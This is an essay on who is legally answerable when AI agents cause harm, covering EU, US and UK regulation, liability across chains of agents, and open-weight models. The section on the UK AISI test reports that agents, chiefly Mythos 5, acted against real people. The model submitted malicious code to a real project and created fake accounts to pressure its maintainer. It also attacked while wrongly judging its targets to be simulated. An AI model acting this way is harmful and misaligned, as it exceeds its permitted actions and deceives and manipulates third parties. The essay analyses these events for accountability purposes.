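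The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. The office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, order a company to preserve data and appoint outside auditors. METR had none of these powers when it investigated OpenAI's agents. If a company refuses, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €274,000 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion. A national authority would normally supervise an agent that another company builds on the same model, so two agents with the same fault may have different supervisors.

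Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before sale. For those that the AI Office supervises, the Commission assigns the assessment to an approved body, and the provider pays that body directly. The provider does not choose its assessor, just as polluting plants in the Gujarat experiment did not choose their auditors, but in Gujarat a central fund paid the auditors.

### Proposals and a probe in the United States

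The US Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which was law on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Outside evaluation | Other main provisions |
|---|---|---|
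| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Mandatory independent verification | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Evaluations under the new regulator | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

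Singh notes that OpenAI supports the verification requirement in the FRONTIER Act. Without binding standards, however, verifiers may mainly check whether companies keep their own promises. Under the MONITOR Act, the government would make a decision before release, but most of the failures in the accounting example arise later, when someone adds a skill or changes a setting.

The SAFE AI Act would change liability the most. If courts read its provision as strict liability, Hugging Face, as a third party, would no longer have to show that OpenAI had been careless for its claim to succeed. The accounting firm's client would gain less. All three proposals target the developers of the most advanced models, so they would do little about a careless operator or the publisher of a faulty skill. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

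The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October that the agency wanted documents from Anthropic and OpenAI on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The FTC can compel evidence that a non-profit evaluator can only request. But its probe concerns possible violations of consumer protection law, and a company could be honest with its customers and still run an agent that harms someone else.

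### Data protection in the UK

UK data protection law is clearer than the AI Act about who is answerable for the leaked tax file. It places most duties on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use personal data. The accounting firm is almost certainly the controller of its client's tax file, whichever agent sent the email. If the leak puts the client at risk, the firm normally has 72 hours after discovering it to tell the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The client can also claim compensation.

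The ICO confirmed on 8 October 2026 that using an agent doesn't change who is legally answerable. Its director of technology regulation said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. In the same statement, the ICO disclosed that it had made enquiries about agents to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. It had taken a similar position on compliance in January, according to A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*.

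The ICO opened a call for evidence, which ran until 20 November and covered themes including security, logging and who counts as the controller. The responses will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The controller becomes difficult to identify if, for example, the email skill sends every message through its developer's server and the developer uses the messages to improve its product. The developer may then be a controller too, and the accounting firm may not know that the server exists.

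### Who should keep which records

In May 2026, Singapore hosted an international meeting on AI safety research. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries then set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including auditability and traceable identity. They concluded that developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source communities share responsibility, because none of them can make an agent trustworthy alone. The principles have no legal force, and the contributors acknowledge that methods for teams of agents and their supply chains are still being researched.

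For auditability, it makes sense to divide the work according to what each party can observe:

- The developer builds the agent so that it can log its inputs, tool calls and software versions, and documents what the log leaves out.
- The operator turns on the logging, keeps the records, and records its own decisions, such as switching off an approval step.
- Whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that passes tasks between agents, records each handover and the authority that came with it.

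The company that runs the orchestration layer is the easiest party to overlook, because it may have built none of the agents and may have no dealings with the person harmed. Yet it may be the only party that can show which agent received which instruction.

### A chain of agents from four firms

Suppose the accounting firm's agent sends the tax file to a second firm's agent for translation. The translation agent passes it to a third firm's formatting agent, which uses a fourth firm's agent to email the result. The email goes to a stranger, and the client loses €100,000. A court finds the four firms 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% responsible, but the firm with the 40% share is insolvent.

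If each firm owes only its own share, the client receives €60,000. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, each controller or processor responsible for the damage owes the client the full amount and can then recover the others' shares from them. (A processor is a company that handles data on a controller's behalf.) The client could therefore collect €100,000 from any one of the solvent firms, and the solvent firms would bear the loss from the insolvency.

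A firm escapes this liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible. That is hard to do without records, so every firm in the chain has a reason to keep a log. The client still needs evidence that somebody broke the data protection rules and that this caused his loss.

The AI Act's supply chain rules fit this case badly, even where the system is high-risk. A provider is supposed to have written agreements with its suppliers, but an agent may pick a translator while it is working, from firms its operator has never heard of. Zhao leaves responsibility across such chains to future work. In the meantime, an operator could restrict its agent to firms that have agreed in advance to share their records. The agent would have fewer services to choose from, but that seems acceptable when it handles tax files.

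### Self-hosted agents and users abroad

An open-weight model is a trained model that its developer has published for anyone to download. If someone runs an agent on such a model at home, legal responsibility can be simple to assign, because one person may be the agent's developer, operator and user. Finding that person is harder, because no model provider has their account details or a copy of the conversation. Investigators therefore depend on the services that the agent contacted. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, so these agents can be quite capable.

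The AI Act doesn't treat someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer. Criminal and civil law still apply, but they don't require a hobbyist to keep logs. A company that ran its own hiring agent on an open-weight model would have the high-risk duties once they take effect, because the Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems.

The model's developer is easier to find but can't recall published copies or see how people use them. Making the developer pay for every later misuse would give victims someone to sue, but it would discourage even careful developers from publishing models. The case for liability is stronger if the developer knew of a serious danger and published the model without testing for it.

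When a user is in another country, investigators may know who is responsible and still be unable to do anything. The AI Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. It also requires non-EU providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, but a criminal hiding behind a proxy service won't do so. The AI Office can't enter premises outside the EU, and a fine may go unpaid if the company has no assets in the EU.

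Authorities then have to turn to companies they can reach, such as the mail service, the payment company or the agent store. These companies can preserve records and cut off access quickly. Making them pay for the harm would be harder to justify, unless they ignored a warning.

### When the evaluator's own test causes the incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. In July 2026, its own testing came under investigation. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), agents attempting a cybersecurity challenge acted against real people and organisations from 25 to 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled.

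AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of them. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

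Both AISI and Anthropic contributed to what happened. AISI, the operator, chose the task, opened the internet connection and disabled the safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Anthropic had trained a model that resorted to fraud against a stranger without being asked.

AISI and Anthropic were both fairly frank, though each could have blamed the other. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In October, AISI (2026) added that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. This is the right standard for an operator, and it applies equally to a business that gives an agent access to its email.

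Admissions of this kind are better evidence than accusations, but they don't make either investigation independent. AISI belongs to a government department and was examining its own test, while Anthropic was examining its own product. Other public bodies face the same difficulty. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the UK's 2026 toolkit for managing AI risks in the public sector calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" without specifying how independent they should be.

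The ICO's enquiries involve a regulator from outside the institute, but its remit is personal data, so it is a poor substitute for a body that could decide whether the whole test was safe enough to run. Evaluators that run dangerous tests should have to satisfy such a body, just as they expect developers to satisfy them.

The case also shows why laws that depend on intent are hard to apply. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, unauthorised access is an offence only if the person responsible knows that it is unauthorised. Nothing AISI has published suggests that its staff knew about the attacks while they were happening, and the law doesn't treat the model as a person.

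Even if it did, nobody could easily establish what the model knew. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. An investigator therefore shouldn't accept a model's written statement that "this is only a test" as an excuse for the model or its operator.

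### Whether existing law is enough

Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* raises the question of whether laws written for human decision-makers can apply coherently to machines that act with considerable independence. The ICO and the FTC are proceeding as if at least some of these laws can. On this view, a company chooses to use an agent and answers for the results as it would with any other tool.

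Singh makes a related argument about the attack on Hugging Face. He objects to describing the agents as "going rogue" because this draws attention away from the conditions OpenAI created. Agents have what he and Passi call "delegated discretion", the freedom to choose how to carry out a task. A company that grants this freedom remains responsible for its limits, even if it couldn't have predicted a particular action. This seems right, and it is a good reason to be wary of special rules for agents that would excuse a company for actions it didn't foresee.

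Legislators can also extend an existing law instead of writing a separate one for agents. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective, which helps claimants when logs are missing. But the directive compensates people mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it probably wouldn't help a client whose tax file had leaked.

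In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d’Avila Garcez (2026) argue that every company in the supply chain should answer for its own contribution, with contracts, certificates and independent checks connecting one layer to the next. In 2021, they write, it was reasonable to hold the company developing an application accountable, but applications now depend on models that change without notice and that even their owners only partly understand. They also see a larger role for supplier licensing, independent safety bodies and incident reporting.

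Percy and d'Avila Garcez go further and suggest that sufficiently autonomous agents may themselves have to be held accountable, possibly through a limited form of legal personhood. This is the least convincing part of their proposal. A law could require each agent to have a compensation fund, but the money would have to come from a person or company. If the agent's liability were limited to the fund, a company could put in €10,000 and owe nothing more when the agent caused €100,000 of harm.

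People disagree partly because they have different gaps in mind. Existing law usually makes someone answerable, which for the tax file is the accounting firm. It does much less to ensure that the evidence is kept, or that an outsider can examine it before a court case begins. The AI Act will improve this for high-risk systems, but an ordinary email agent can expose a client's finances without being classed as high-risk.

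A law that only required logging for agents that send private data or move money would be easier to justify than one that gave agents a new legal status. Small firms could reasonably object to the cost and to having to keep more personal data. Most of the duty should therefore fall on developers, who can build the logging once for all their customers, and the law should limit how long operators keep the records. If an accounting firm then turned the logging off, it could at least be held accountable for that decision.
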